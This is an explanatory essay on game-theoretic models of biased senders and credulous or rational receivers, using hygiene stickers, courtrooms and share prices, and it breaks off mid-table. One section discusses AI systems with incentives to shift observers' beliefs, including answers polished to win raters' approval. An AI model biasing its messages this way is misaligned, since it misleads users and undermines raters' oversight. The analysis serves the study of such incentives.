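# Do people discount biased messages? Rational-receiver models, human credulity and what the gap means for AI

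## Biased senders, receivers and two kinds of harm

In economics, strategic communication is communication between a sender and a receiver who want different things from it. The sender knows something and chooses what to say or show. The receiver sees the message, forms a belief and acts on it. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have studied how much a sender can gain by slanting or withholding information when the receiver knows the sender has a motive to do so. The same question now comes up for AI systems, which can also gain from what people believe.

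When local officers inspect a café's kitchen in England, they give it a hygiene rating from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good"). The law in Wales and Northern Ireland requires the owner to display the rating, but in England the owner decides, so a passer-by who sees no sticker in the window has to judge what its absence means. The owner is the sender, the passer-by is the receiver, and the message is the sticker or the empty window. The passer-by's belief is a set of probabilities over the possible ratings, and her action is to eat there or walk on.

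The owner wants the customer to eat there whatever the rating, but the customer wants to eat there only if the kitchen is clean. This difference is the owner's bias. When actions lie on a scale, bias is a number, b, equal to the distance between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. If a meal is worth £8 to a customer who knows the rating, and the owner wants her to pay £10, then b is £2.

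### What an empty window means

In autumn 2025 the Food Standards Agency, which runs the rating scheme with local authorities, sent mystery shoppers to 448 outlets in England. They found stickers at 81% of outlets rated 5, 51% of those rated 4 and 29% of those rated 3. One of the 20 outlets rated 2 or lower displayed a sticker. In Wales, where owners must display the sticker, 16 of 19 such outlets did.

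An empty window in England is therefore evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. The rule is a formula for revising a probability after seeing a message:

P(rating | message) = P(message | rating) × P(rating) / P(message)

P(rating) is the prior, the probability before any message arrives. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2026), the technical report on the audit, has the share of English businesses at each rating, which can serve as the prior. For 1,000 outlets, with rounding, the sum looks like this:

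| Rating | Outlets | Share with no sticker | Empty windows | Share of all empty windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 748 | 19% | 142 | 48% |
| 4 | 149 | 49% | 73 | 25% |
| 3 | 67 | 71% | 48 | 16% |
| 0–2 | 37 | 95% | 35 | 12% |

Before looking at the window, the passer-by should estimate the chance of a rating of 2 or lower at just under 4%. If she sees no sticker, she should raise that to about 12%. The 95% figure comes from only 20 outlets, but a separate audit of 413 low-rated outlets found stickers at 18% of them, and using that result instead still gives about 10%.

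The arithmetic is easy, but the third column is hard to fill in because she has to know the sender's strategy, meaning how owners at each rating behave. A sophisticated receiver works this out and adjusts her reading of the message, which is called discounting. A naive receiver treats the empty window as if it carried no information and keeps her estimate at 4%.

Owners' behaviour depends in turn on how customers react. The average English rating is about 4.6, so if customers assume a café with no sticker is average, an owner with a 4 does better by not displaying it. Once customers start to take a missing sticker as a sign of a 3 or worse, the same owner does better by putting it up. In an equilibrium, each party does best given the others' strategies, and beliefs follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule, so no one has a reason to adjust further. In the simplest models, adjustment continues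 until every sender but the worst discloses, a process called unraveling. Disclosure in England falls well short of that, partly for practical reasons. Of the owners who displayed nothing, 26% told the agency's interviewers that they had nowhere suitable to put a sticker and 18% that they had never received one.

Equilibrium, then, assumes a receiver who knows the sender's strategy. Much of the disagreement over biased messages is about how often real people do.

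### Three settings

How far a sender can mislead a receiver depends on the rules of the exchange, and theorists work mainly with three sets of rules. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. The hygiene sticker comes close to this, since 95% of the stickers on display across all English outlets were correct. But of the 413 low-rated outlets, 71 displayed a sticker, and only one of those stickers showed the current rating. Most of the 71 seem to have dated from an earlier inspection.

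Cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send and that nobody can check, such as a restaurant owner's claim to customers that the kitchen is spotless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such talk can still carry information, but only coarsely. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The receiver learns more when the two parties' preferences are closer.

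Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats these two settings as the ends of a continuum. Senders in his model face a penalty for lying, which may come from audits, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. The model reduces to cheap talk when the penalty is zero and approaches a world in which nobody lies as the penalty grows without limit.

In the third setting, the sender can commit in advance to a reporting rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call before knowing whether the defendant is guilty, and must by law report the results.

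The courtroom example works in all three settings. Under cheap talk, the prosecutor would say "guilty" every time, so the judge learns nothing from him. She acquits all 100 defendants and is wrong about the 30 who are guilty. Under verifiable disclosure, suppose he has proof whenever the defendant is guilty. He shows it whenever he has it, so she infers that the defendant is innocent when he shows none, and she makes no mistakes. Under commitment, his best investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for three in seven of the innocent, which is another 30 people. A "guilty" report is then right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, even though she knows he designed the investigation to get convictions. She is wrong about 30 defendants, as many as under cheap talk, so the investigation has not made her more accurate.

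*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) combines the three settings in one model that varies whether the sender can misreport and how likely he is to have to follow the rule he announced. The model predicts that more commitment makes a sender reveal more when he is free to lie and less when he is not. The courtroom figures fit this prediction at the extremes, and participants in the paper's laboratory experiment followed it on average.

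### Systematic error and lost information

The judge is not misled on average in any of these three courtrooms. Under cheap talk, she puts the chance of guilt at 30% for every defendant. Under disclosure, she is certain of guilt in 30 cases and of innocence in 70. Under commitment, she thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60 cases and is certain of innocence in 40. In each courtroom her beliefs average 30%, the true rate, as they must for anyone who applies Bayes' rule to the sender's actual strategy. The harm under cheap talk and commitment is lost information, because her beliefs are right on average but less precise than they could have been.

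A naive judge in the cheap-talk courtroom believes the prosecutor every time and convicts all 100 defendants. Her average belief in guilt is 100%, but only 30% of the defendants are guilty. This is systematic error, which means that beliefs are wrong in the same direction on average.

Both harms occur in the café example. If every sticker were accurate, a naive customer who walked past all 1,000 outlets would on average put the chance of a low rating at about 1.3%, when the true share is 3.7%, because she gives outlets without stickers the benefit of the doubt. A sophisticated customer's estimates would average 3.7%, but she would still be worse off than a customer in Cardiff because she cannot tell the 142 excellent kitchens without stickers from the 35 poor ones.

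Receivers can also be systematically too suspicious. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants decide before each routine inspection whether to have a letter grade posted online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and that 49% of the restaurants that declined would have earned an A. Among A restaurants, those with cleaner records were less likely to post. The researchers attribute this to countersignaling, in which the best restaurants stay silent to set themselves apart from merely good ones that are eager to show a grade. A diner who assumed that every missing grade was a D would have been badly wrong, always by underrating the restaurant.

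The two harms need different remedies. A naive customer would benefit from learning what it usually means when a restaurant has no hygiene rating in the window. A sophisticated customer already knows, so only a change in what owners reveal, such as the Welsh display law, can help her.

### Lying and deception

Neither harm is quite the same as lying or deception, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes them. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes what the sender believes to be true, whatever its effect on the audience. By this definition, an owner who knows that the kitchen's rating has dropped to a 1 and leaves the old 5 in the window is lying, even if nobody walks past.

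Deception depends on how the audience reads the message. A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent some other message n that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Formally, the belief after m is a blend of the belief after n and a belief that rules the truth out:

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief giving the truth zero probability), with p below 1

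Suppose a café has a rating of 4 but no sticker in its window. A sticker would have made the passer-by certain of the 4. Without one, she gives the true rating a probability of only 25% and false ratings the other 75%, so p is about 0.25 and the silence is deceptive, even though the owner has said nothing false. Oddly, the definition also applies to a café with a 5 whose owner has nowhere to put the sticker, because the formal test does not depend on motive. Sobel uses a separate word, bluff, for deception that serves the sender.

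Lies can also fail to deceive. If every referee adds ten points to every candidate and every reader takes ten off, readers end up with accurate beliefs even though the letters are full of lies. An honest referee would do harm here, because readers would take ten points off his candidate too. Senders in Kartik's model face the same problem. Nearly all of them exaggerate, at some loss to themselves, and the receiver allows for it. She recovers the truth exactly except near the top of the scale, where senders have no room left to exaggerate, so they bunch together on the highest claims and she loses information.

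A receiver can be deceived in this sense in a single case without being systematically wrong, meaning wrong on average. A rational receiver of cheap talk will sometimes act on a message that leaves her worse off than another message would have. She knows this will happen, but Sobel points out that she could avoid it only by ignoring the sender altogether, which would hurt her more.

### When the sender is an AI system

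An AI system has an incentive to influence beliefs when its score or goal depends on what an observer (the receiver) comes to believe. One formal model of this is the observer-aware Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decision-making that Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the agent's reward as depending on the state of its surroundings, the action it takes and the observer's belief. This incentive isn't necessarily harmful. For example, the model can be used to design agents whose aims are easy for a bystander to read.

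Such an incentive can also arise when the goal doesn't mention beliefs. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes how to look for such incentives by drawing a system's decisions, its objective and the rest of the world as a graph whose arrows stand for cause and effect. In one example, a question-answering system may have an incentive to change the world through its answers, although its designers wanted only predictions. If a path on the graph leads from the answer, through a reader's belief, to the system's score, shifting that belief is one way to raise the score.

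A sender's incentive to bias a message, however, does not determine whether the receiver will be misled. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines a system as deceptive if its signals systematically induce false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the system's favour, whether or not the system intends this. A system could have a strong incentive to bias its answers and still not meet this definition if its readers discounted them correctly. Even the observer-aware model needs an assumption about how the observer forms beliefs from what she sees, and its inventors mostly assumed that she uses Bayes' rule.

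Views differ on how much human error this incentive causes. On the rational-receiver view, people who know of a bias allow for it, so they make no systematic error and at most lose information. A second view holds that many people take claims at face value or read nothing into silence, so the incentive produces predictable error. The laboratory studies that Fréchette and colleagues review tend to support this view, finding that receivers trust cheap talk too much and are not suspicious enough of senders who withhold evidence. A third view, largely from psychology and the study of communication, is that people mostly have good grounds for their trust, and that when they err, they more often reject sound information than accept falsehoods.

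## Why fully rational receivers are not systematically misled

The rational-receiver view rests on the rule that kept the judge's beliefs at 30% on average in all three courtrooms. Suppose a receiver knows how the sender chooses his messages, and let E[θ | m] be her estimate of a quantity θ after message m. Across all the messages she might see, weighted by how often each one arrives,

average of E[θ | m] = E[θ]

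where E[θ] is her estimate before any message. If some messages raise her estimate, others must lower it by enough to balance. A sender can decide which messages do which, and he can make them vague, but he cannot lift the average, however strong his bias. How much she learns, and what she ends up doing, depends on the rules of the exchange.

### Why silence gives a sender away

Rational suspicion protects receivers best when disclosures are verifiable. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reduces this setting to a simple game. The sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or stays silent, but cannot show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

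Let the five numbers be equally likely. If the receiver reads nothing into silence, she guesses 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or a 5 then do better by showing their numbers. Once they do, the silent senders hold only 1s, 2s and 3s, so she should lower her guess to 2. That gives a sender with a 3 a reason to disclose, and the process continues:

| Her guess after silence | Senders who gain by disclosing | Senders still silent | Average of the silent |
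|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a sender with a 1 gets a guess of 1 whether he speaks or not. Nobody has a reason to change what they do, and the receiver knows every number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves unraveling without the table's four rounds of suspicion, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In equilibrium, the receiver can't underrate any sender, because a sender who wants to look good would show his number if she did. So each of her errors is either zero or an overestimate. Bayes' rule also makes her errors average zero, which is possible only if every error is zero.

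Milgrom's example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and a buyer who decides how much to order. The salesman can be as vague as he likes, as long as what he says is true. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst that his statement allows, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she concludes that it only just meets it, so he gains nothing by being vague.

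In a variant of the example, the buyer has time to look at only three of the salesman's ten test results. He shows her the best three, and she infers that the other seven are no better than the worst of these. If the worst is 80 out of 100, she treats the rest as 80 or below. She knows less than the salesman, but his selection doesn't mislead her.

### What survives when nobody can check

The sender in a cheap-talk game can say anything, so his silence no longer reveals what he is hiding. Crawford and Sobel showed that he still conveys some information, and a small example shows how much. The truth θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to θ, while the sender wants her to take an action equal to θ + 0.1, so his bias b is 0.1. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action the receiver takes and the action that party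 wants.

The sender can't credibly report an exact number. If the receiver took such reports at face value, a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. If she expected that and subtracted 0.1, he would report 0.7, and so on until the exaggeration reached the top of the scale and she could learn nothing from the numbers.

The sender can still communicate credibly with two coarse messages, "low" for θ below 0.3 and "high" for θ above it. After "low", the receiver knows only that θ lies between 0 and 0.3, so her best action is the midpoint, 0.15. After "high", it is 0.65. The dividing line has to be where the sender is indifferent between the two messages. At θ = 0.3 he wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If θ is 0.2, he wants 0.3, and "low" gets him closer. He would like to exaggerate a little, but his only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which would raise the action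 too far.

To find the line for any b, call it x and set the action the sender wants there halfway between the two actions on offer:

x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

This gives x = ½ − 2b, or 0.3 when b is 0.1. The upper interval is then longer than the lower one by 4b, or 0.4 here. With more intervals, each is still 4b longer than the one below it. Three intervals would therefore need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long, so at most two fit. When b is 0.01, up to seven fit. Once b reaches 0.25, even two don't fit, and messages convey no information.

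The receiver's actions in the example average 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which is also the average truth. The bias makes her beliefs less precise but doesn't shift them on average. Her average squared error is 0.031, against 0.083 if she heard nothing and zero if she heard the exact truth. The imprecision raises the sender's average loss by the same amount, from 0.01 if he could commit to telling the exact truth to 0.041. He would therefore choose to make that commitment before learning θ. Without it, he would exaggerate once he learned θ, and because she knows this, both end up worse off.

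The result still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

The size of the loss depends on the channel as well as on b. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found that a small chance of garbled messages makes the parties better off at almost every level of bias in this setting. They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson, in which a sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. He releases it in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds, and if it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or never left. If the pigeon were perfectly reliable, its absence would reveal the other situation, and the sender might refuse to communicate.

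### Influence without error

So far, the receiver has avoided false beliefs by being rational, and the sender has gained nothing on average from his bias. But in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor gains by using an investigation to raise convictions from none to 60 in every 100 cases, even though the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt still averages 30%.

The prosecutor succeeds because the judge convicts once she is at least 50% sure of guilt. She acquits at both 30% and 0%, so he loses nothing by lowering her belief to zero for 40 of every 100 defendants. Under Bayes' rule, this lets him raise her belief for the other 60 to 50%, just enough for her to convict. The largest share of defendants he can get convicted is her prior divided by her threshold, 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If she required 90% certainty, it would be 0.3/0.9, or 33%, only slightly more than the 30% who are guilty.

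The prosecutor would gain nothing if, instead of giving a verdict, the judge set a fine of £10 for each percentage point of probability that the defendant was guilty. Her average belief would be 30% whatever investigation he chose, so the average fine would always be £300. He can gain from a verdict because it jumps from acquittal to conviction at a certain level of belief. Being right on average protects a receiver from influence only when her action moves in proportion to her belief, and decisions to convict, buy or vote don't move that way.

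Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other rules of communication would give the sender more. So any prosecutor could get a rational judge with this prior and threshold to convict at most 60% of defendants, compared with 100% for a naive judge.

The prosecutor needs to commit to an investigation, but he doesn't need to disclose all its results. If the judge knows which tests he ordered, and he can hide results but not forge them, the outcome stays the same, because she treats a missing result as bad for his case. If he can forge results, he loses his advantage. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study a sender who commits publicly to an investigation, sees the result in private and then says whatever he likes. They find that if the sender wants the same action in every case, as the prosecutor does, the possible outcomes are those of ordinary cheap talk, so the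 judge would go back to acquitting everyone.

Some real senders have this kind of commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that adopt a coarse grading policy and drug companies that must register a trial before enrolling anyone. But *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that a sender who already knows the truth and can make any true statement, however vague, can sometimes do as well without commitment. The proofs of unraveling assume that the receiver can fine-tune her response, such as by ordering a little more or a little less. If she can only buy or walk away, a seller whose product is good enough to sell anyway has no reason to distinguish himself from sellers whose products are slightly worse.

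Suppose that a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer wants it only if she expects at least 0.7. If every seller revealed his product's exact quality, 30% of products would sell. If instead every seller whose product has a quality of 0.4 or more says only "at least 0.4", the statement is true and the average quality of these products is 0.7, so the buyer buys. Sales double to 60%, the same rise that the prosecutor achieves with his investigation. The buyer wouldn't have bought half of those products if she had known their exact quality, but her beliefs contain no systematic error.

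There is another equilibrium in which she reads "at least 0.4" as exactly 0.4, as Milgrom's buyer would, so the best sellers have to be precise. Rationality alone doesn't determine which of the two equilibria she will be in. The café customer also has only two choices, to eat there or walk on. If she is willing to eat somewhere with a 12% chance of a low rating, an owner with a rating of 5 doesn't need the sticker to bring her in.

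### Why senders distort even when nobody believes them

Senders may keep distorting their messages even when rational receivers discount the distortion correctly. Stein (1989) showed this in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, contrary to a 1986 argument by the economist Michael Jensen. Jensen had argued that company managers who care about the share price won't inflate profits, because the stock market is unlikely to be fooled.

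Suppose a company's underlying profit is £100 million and investors expect its managers to inflate the figure by £10 million. If the managers report £110 million, investors subtract £10 million and the shares trade at the right price. If the managers instead report the true £100 million, investors can't tell that the figure is honest, so they still subtract £10 million and undervalue the company, as if it had made £90 million.

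Managers and investors would both prefer a world in which managers didn't inflate profits and investors didn't discount them. That can't last, because if investors took profits at face value, managers could raise the share price by inflating them. Stein compares this situation, which economists call signal jamming, to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off.

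Stein's managers don't falsify the accounts. They "borrow" from next year's profit by selling assets too early or by skipping investments that would have paid off later. The first pound they borrow costs 1 + r pounds next year, where r is the rate at which investors discount the future, so it does no harm. Each further pound costs more. The managers stop when the cost of the last pound, c′, reaches

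c′ = [(1 + r)/(1 − s)] × [1 + sw/r]

where s is the fraction of their own shares that they are about to sell at the market price, and w is the weight that investors put on this year's profit when they forecast later ones. If s is zero, c′ equals 1 + r and there is no distortion. With r at 10%, s at 5% and w at 0.2, c′ is about 1.27. The managers will give up £1.27 next year to show an extra £1 now, although anything above £1.10 makes the company poorer. In effect, they reject every hard-to-see investment that returns less than 27%.

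The distortion depends on w, the amount by which investors' beliefs respond to the figure. The formula has no term for investors' error because in equilibrium they are right. Stein uses this to explain why young technology companies could invest heavily and report losses without suffering for it. Investors learned little about such a company's future from its current profit, so the company had little reason to inflate it.

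The formula also undermines a piece of evidence that Jensen relied on. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which he took as a sign that managers were not underinvesting. But if managers accept only projects that return 27% or more, each announcement is better news, and should raise the price more, than if they accepted everything above 10%. Direct evidence of the distortion is hard to get because the model applies only to spending, such as looking after clients or keeping prices low to win market share, that outsiders can't tell apart from ordinary costs, and company accounts don't identify it.

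Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) applies similar reasoning to careers. Employers infer ability from performance and set wages accordingly, so workers have a reason to improve today's results in ways their employers can't observe. Suppose everyone in an office stays late to look able. The boss allows for the extra hours and judges everyone's ability correctly, but anyone who went home at five would look less able than she is. The extra hours may produce something useful, whereas Stein's managers destroy value. The same could happen with an AI system that training rewards for its raters' approval. Even if the raters know that it polishes its answers to please them, and allow for this, a less polished answer would look worse than it is.

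### What rational discounting requires

These results assume that the receiver knows the sender's bias and strategy. Unraveling also requires that disclosure costs the sender little and that the receiver is certain he has the information. When one of these conditions fails, even a fully rational receiver does worse.

The buyer in Milgrom's model can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", so she can always tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom noted that in a more realistic model she would be unsure how much data the salesman had, and he left that model for others to develop. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed a case of this kind in 1985.

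In the game with numbers from 1 to 5, suppose that only half of the senders hold proof of their number and the others have no way to show that they lack it. Of 100 senders, 50 are silent because they have nothing to show, and their numbers average 3. Ten more hold proof of a 1 and hide it. If the ten with proof of a 2 hide it as well, the average among the 70 silent senders is

(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2)/70 = 2.57

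A sender with a 2 is happy with that guess but a sender with a 3 is not, so unraveling stops there. The receiver is still right on average, but she overrates the 20 senders who are hiding something and underrates the 50 who aren't. Café owners in England who never received a sticker are like those 50. Senders may also exploit her doubt by staying uninformed themselves. Jin and colleagues cite work showing that a seller may avoid testing his product so that nobody can later demand the results.

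Disclosure costs stop the process in a similar way. Suppose all senders again hold proof, but showing it costs them the equivalent of 1.25 points of the receiver's guess. When she reads silence as 3, only a sender with a 5 discloses. The average of the silent senders falls to 2.5, so a sender with a 4 now discloses too, since he nets 2.75. That lowers the average to 2. A sender with a 3 would net only 1.75 by disclosing, so he stays silent, and the receiver can't tell a 1 from a 3.

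Disclosure can be costly even without a fee. A company that publishes good figures this year will find it harder to explain withholding them next year, and a drug company that discusses the risks of its products may fear lawsuits. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, each sender reveals less if he expects others to reveal more, and a receiver can end up worse off with more senders.

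When a receiver can't tell which senders are biased upward, she discounts good news the most. Suppose that nobody can check the senders' claims, that half of the senders always tell the truth, and that the other half want the highest guess they can get. The receiver knows these proportions but not which senders are honest. Biased senders won't claim a 1, 2 or 3, so she can believe those claims completely. Biased senders split between claiming a 4 and claiming a 5 until both claims earn the same guess, because if one earned more, some would switch to it and lower its guess. With 100 senders, about 13 of the biased ones claim a 4 and 37 claim a 5, and the receiver guesses 3.4 after either claim. Her guess for an honest sender with a 5 is therefore more than a point and a half too low.

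In that example, the honest senders have no choice but to tell the truth. Blume and colleagues describe a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which even unbiased senders choose their words strategically, and the pattern is much the same. The unbiased senders can reveal bad news exactly, but only when it is bad enough.

The hardest condition to justify is that the receiver knows the sender's strategy. In Stein's model, investors must know that the company inflates its profit by £10 million. If it really inflates its profit by £15 million, they value the company as if its profit were £5 million higher than it is, even though they reason perfectly from what they believe. Defenders of the equilibrium view can reply that experience will correct the mistake, because a receiver who hears from the same sender repeatedly should eventually work out what his messages mean.

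*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) shows that a rational receiver may not learn the truth even from a very large number of messages. In one example, a doctor reads a series of studies of a drug, each with a 75% chance of being correct, and tells patients after each one whether it favours the drug. An honest doctor reports every result correctly, while a malevolent one reports the opposite of every result. Suppose that, after a very large number of reports, 75% have been favourable. Either the drug works and the doctor is honest, or it doesn't work and he has lied every time. More reports can't help patients tell which is true, because both explanations predict that 75% will be favourable.

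Write λ for the patient's initial probability that the doctor is honest and ω for her initial probability that the drug works. In the long run, her belief that it works settles at

λω / [λω + (1 − λ)(1 − ω)]

If she starts with no view about the drug, so that ω is 50%, this equals λ. After hearing the same reports, a patient who gives the doctor an 80% chance of being honest ends up 80% sure that the drug works, while one who gives him a 30% chance ends up 70% sure that it doesn't.

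A doctor paid by the manufacturer can achieve something similar without knowing anything about the drug. He can ignore the studies and call 75% of them favourable, as an honest doctor would if the drug worked. If he called every study favourable, patients would know that he couldn't be reading them honestly and would ignore him. Suppose a patient knows that her doctor is either honest or paid and reporting in this way, puts the chance that he is honest at 80%, and again starts with no view about the drug. After seeing that 75% of his reports are favourable, she will be 83% sure that the drug works. If he is in fact the paid doctor and the drug is useless, she will stay at 83% permanently.

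Cheng and Hsiaw also let receivers pay to check the truth after hearing the messages. Those who check learn more, but too few check in equilibrium to make senders more honest. Concern for reputation can make more senders truthful, but it can also reduce what receivers learn. For some senders, it is too weak to make them honest but strong enough to rule out the equilibrium in which receivers learn something.

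All of this is consistent with the rule that beliefs average out, because the rule averages over all the doctors a patient might have had. The patient who is 83% sure will be right on average across those doctors, provided that 80% of them really are honest. But with the doctor she actually has, every new report leaves her wrong in the same direction. When two patients start with different levels of trust, at most one can be right about the proportion of honest doctors.

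## What happens when some receivers take messages at face value

A receiver who misunderstands the sender's strategy will be wrong on average, even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly. Theorists of credulity add this mistake to the rational-receiver model and keep most of the rest. Senders still choose the message that serves them best, and receivers still choose the best action given their beliefs. But some receivers are mistaken about what a message means, and the sender knows it. He can then shift the average belief, which he couldn't do when everyone understood his strategy.

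The theories differ over what these receivers get wrong. In one, receivers overlook how other people's actions depend on what those people know. In another, they start from the literal meaning of a message and adjust it through one or two steps of reasoning.

### Neglecting what other people know

The first theory takes its name from the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the highest bid tends to come from the company with the most optimistic survey. A company that ignores this when bidding pays too much if it wins. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, generalise this mistake in a model where players know how often other people take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information.

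Suppose a used car is priced at $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller will accept $1,000 only for a lemon, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer knows that sellers agree to the price half the time, but she thinks that owners of good cars agree as often as owners of lemons. She therefore expects the car to be worth $1,500 and buys it.

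A number χ (chi), between 0 and 1, measures how cursed she is. Her belief is a weighted average of the prior and the belief that Bayes' rule would give her:

belief after seeing an action = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × correct belief

The buyer puts the chance of a good car at χ/2, so she values the car at $1,500χ and buys if χ is above two-thirds. Similarly, a passer-by with a χ of 0.5 who saw no hygiene rating in a café's window would raise her estimate of the chance that the rating is low from 4% to about 8%, when the correct figure is 12%.

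Eyster and Rabin argue that some kinds of experience would produce such mistakes, rather than correct them as defenders of equilibrium expect. If new bidders see past bids but never learn what the bidders knew or what the objects were worth, they will learn how often each bid occurs but not what it reveals. Café customers are in a similar position because they see many empty windows but rarely find out the ratings behind them. However, this argument supports only complete neglect. Eyster and Rabin doubt that a similar argument would justify their exact formula for χ between 0 and 1, and they defend it mainly because it fits the data.

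One experiment they discuss shows how persistent the error can be. A seller knows the value of a company, which could be anything from 0 to 100, and the company would be worth 50% more to the buyer. The seller accepts any bid above the company's value. If the seller accepts a bid of 60, the company is worth 30 on average, or 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. Every positive bid loses money on average, so a rational buyer offers nothing. A fully cursed buyer would bid 37.5, but most of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects bid between 50 and 75. When another team let people play 20 rounds and see their earnings after each, the average bid fell only from 57 to 55. Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because people bid more than even a fully cursed buyer would.

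In the experiments that Eyster and Rabin examine, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than χ = 0, except in one condition of a mock-jury study. They also admit that the model makes some odd predictions. For example, a cursed buyer will bid for a company that both sides know is worth less to her than to its owner. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the model to games played in several stages.

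The theory explains why people read too little into silence, but not why they believe what they hear. When an owner says his kitchen is spotless, a fully cursed customer keeps her prior belief about it, because she sees no link between what he says and what he knows. To explain why someone would believe him, a theory has to assume that words have a literal meaning and that receivers start from it.

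### Starting from the literal meaning

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) begins with the D-Day landings of 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy. Because the two sides wanted opposite things, any information in the feint would have helped the Germans and hurt the Allies, who would then have done better to make it uninformative. In equilibrium, the Germans should therefore have ignored the feint, but they overdefended Calais.

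Crawford's explanation uses level-k reasoning, in which k is the number of steps a person takes beyond a naive starting point. In Crawford (2019), *Deceived while Rational?*, a set of lecture slides, he sets out the version for exaggeration. A level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. Each higher level does what is best against an opponent who has taken fewer steps, or in the receiver's case the same number. If the true value is x and the sender wants an action b above it, the first few levels look like this:

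| Level | What the sender reports | What a receiver who hears m concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | m |
| 1 | x + b | m − b |
| 2 | x + 2b | m − 2b |

The same chain of exaggeration makes exact reports impossible in Crawford and Sobel's model, but here people stop after a step or two. Crawford cites experiments in which people playing a game for the first time take only a few steps, though the number varies from person to person. Because they start from the literal meaning and stop early, they remain somewhat credulous however well they reason from there.

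A receiver one level below the sender overestimates by b and a receiver one level above underestimates by b, so the theory predicts misplaced suspicion as well as credulity. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road and falls into the trap. Crawford puts Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3.

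The 2003 model mixes such people with sophisticated players, who know how common each type is. If sophisticated players are common, messages between enemies carry no information and don't change the outcome. If they are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses whichever message fools the most common kind of receiver. He can even beat a sophisticated receiver, because she has prepared for the less sophisticated senders she is more likely to meet.

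Crawford's theory is about first encounters. He accepts that people who play the same game often enough will learn the equilibrium, whereas Eyster and Rabin's bidders can stay cursed however many auctions they watch. The theories therefore differ on whether people will learn to discount messages from a sender they deal with every day, and much depends on whether those people ever find out what was true.

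### Exaggerating to a mixed audience

Level-k models take the mix of levels as given and describe what each level does. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, assume a simpler audience and derive exactly how much a sender should exaggerate to it. A fraction α of receivers, the naive share, believes every message. The rest are sophisticated and know the sender's strategy.

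Take an analyst who tells the market what a share is worth. The true value is x, and he wants investors' average valuation to be x + b. Suppose that sophisticated investors can work out x from his report m. The average valuation is then (1 − α)x + αm, and he gets exactly what he wants if

(1 − α)x + αm = x + b

Solving for m gives

m = x + b/α

The analyst adds b/α to every valuation. Sophisticated investors subtract it and recover x, as assumed, while naive investors overvalue the share by b/α. The analyst has no reason to change his report, because the average investor valuation is already where he wants it.

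If b is £1 and the share is worth £50, the numbers are:

| Naive share (α) | Report | Naive investors' error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
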